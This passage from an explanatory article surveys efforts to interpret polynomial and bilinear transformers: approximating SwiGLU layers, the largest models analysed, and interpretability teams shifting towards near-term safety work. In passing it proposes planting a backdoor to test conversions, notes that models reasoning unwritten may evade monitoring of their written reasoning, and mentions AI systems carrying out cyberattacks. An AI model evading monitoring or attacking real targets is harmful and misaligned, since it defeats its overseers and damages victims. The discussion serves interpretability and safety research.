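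Pearce and colleagues report only the loss, which doesn't show whether the converted model computes its predictions the same way as the original, because different computations can predict text equally well. One could test this by training SAEs on the original model and checking whether their features fire on the same text in the converted one, or by planting a backdoor before conversion and checking whether it survives. This matters for safety work because auditors want to understand the model people use, and directions read from the converted weights describe the converted model.

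### Approximating gated layers without retraining

A different approach leaves the SwiGLU model alone and asks what a polynomial can reveal about it. guydar, in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, compares a SwiGLU layer with the bilinear layer that has the same weights. Along an output direction u, the two layers compute

S_bil(x) = Σₕ sₕ(lₕᵀx)(rₕᵀx) and S_swi(x) = Σₕ g(lₕᵀx) sₕ(lₕᵀx)(rₕᵀx)

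where s = Dᵀu as before, and g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the gate. guydar proves that if the bilinear layer responds strongly to x, the SwiGLU layer responds at least half as strongly to x or to −x, in the limit of very long inputs. In fact the limit isn't necessary. Because g(z) + g(−z) = 1 for every z, and the products are the same for x and −x,

S_swi(x) + S_swi(−x) = S_bil(x)

for inputs of any length. The top eigenvectors of a SwiGLU layer's "interaction matrix" are therefore directions to which the real layer responds strongly. The guarantee is weak, though. The strong response may be to −x, which real inputs may never resemble, and the SwiGLU layer may respond even more strongly to other directions. guydar didn't test the idea on a trained model.

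*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, by Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg, instead finds the quadratic polynomial that best fits a layer. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. The fit depends on averages over many variables, and they prove that each reduces to a few easily computed averages over a single variable. The method covers gated layers as well as ordinary ones. However, their experiments used a small ReLU network trained on MNIST, for which the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. They modelled the digits as a mixture of Gaussians, but the exact formula for a mixture required too much computation even for this network, so they fine-tuned a simpler solution on samples.

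A SwiGLU unit can be harder to fit. Suppose z = lᵀx and w = rᵀx are independent standard Gaussians. The best quadratic approximation of Swish₁(z) · w is then about 0.5zw + 0.21w, which explains 82% of the variance. The fit for a real layer could be better or worse, depending on the size of its gate inputs and how its units' errors combine.

A method can also be exact for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for models such as Llama 3.2 by freezing the output of each activation function at its value for a particular text. This leaves a linear map that reproduces the layer's output on that text. But each text has its own map, so the result doesn't describe the layer's behaviour on all inputs.

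### The largest models that researchers have read

Researchers have trained larger polynomial models than they have managed to interpret.

| Model | Parameters | Published analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer with bilinear attention only | 2.9 million | Similarity between stages of training |
| One-layer TinyStories transformer | 22 million | Eigenvectors for words such as "swim" |
| Six-layer TinyStories transformer | 33 million | The negation circuit |
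| 12-layer and 16-layer FineWeb transformers | 162 and 335 million | How well eigenvectors predict SAE features in one layer |
| Riggs's fully polynomial transformer | About 500 million | Training loss |
| Converted TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | Training loss |

The 335-million-parameter model appears to be the largest with any published analysis of features. The evidence for that model is mainly correlational, and the only circuit that Pearce and colleagues explained in words comes from a model a tenth its size.

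The smallest model in the table is the only transformer that anyone has analysed as a whole from its weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion tokens and compared 101 checkpoints from the training run. Tensor similarity revealed several periods of training with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. This shows that the calculation works through two layers of attention, but it doesn't explain what changed at the transitions. Embeddings and output weights make up almost three quarters of the model's parameters.

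Reading the features also takes far more human time than computing them. At one minute each, reading the 2.1 million SAE features in the example above would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Language models could do much of this reading, but a description of each feature wouldn't explain how thousands of them work together.

Riggs has run into this problem even in small models. In September 2026, Riggs wrote that reverse-engineering a language task in tensor transformers was still very hard, and that a model the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) remained out of reach. This is consistent with the results for the 335-million-parameter model, because predicting features in one layer is much easier than explaining how a whole network performs a task.

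Riggs argues that tensor transformers are easier to analyse than ordinary ones, because every standard tool of linear algebra applies to them. A researcher who can't explain how one performs a task is missing something more basic than a way to handle activation functions, and Riggs thinks it's better to find this out on the easier model. Riggs also doesn't think the approach depends on the leading AI companies adopting polynomial models. Smaller models built for a single job could be worth a higher training cost if people could understand them well enough to rely on them, and interpretable models of biological data might lead to discoveries about how genes work. But Riggs says that tensor transformers can't yet be offered as a safer alternative, because nobody can interpret them well enough. Riggs estimates that only about four or five people were working on them full time in early 2026.

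Larger interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on decomposing networks into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, but has shifted over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring what they write may catch fewer problems. The team also has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

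Neither change reflected a judgment about bilinear layers. But a team that must find out this month why a deployed model misbehaved can't wait for someone to train a polynomial replacement, and a converted copy might not misbehave for the same reason. Riggs is betting on a longer timescale, and the bet depends on someone first explaining a small model completely.
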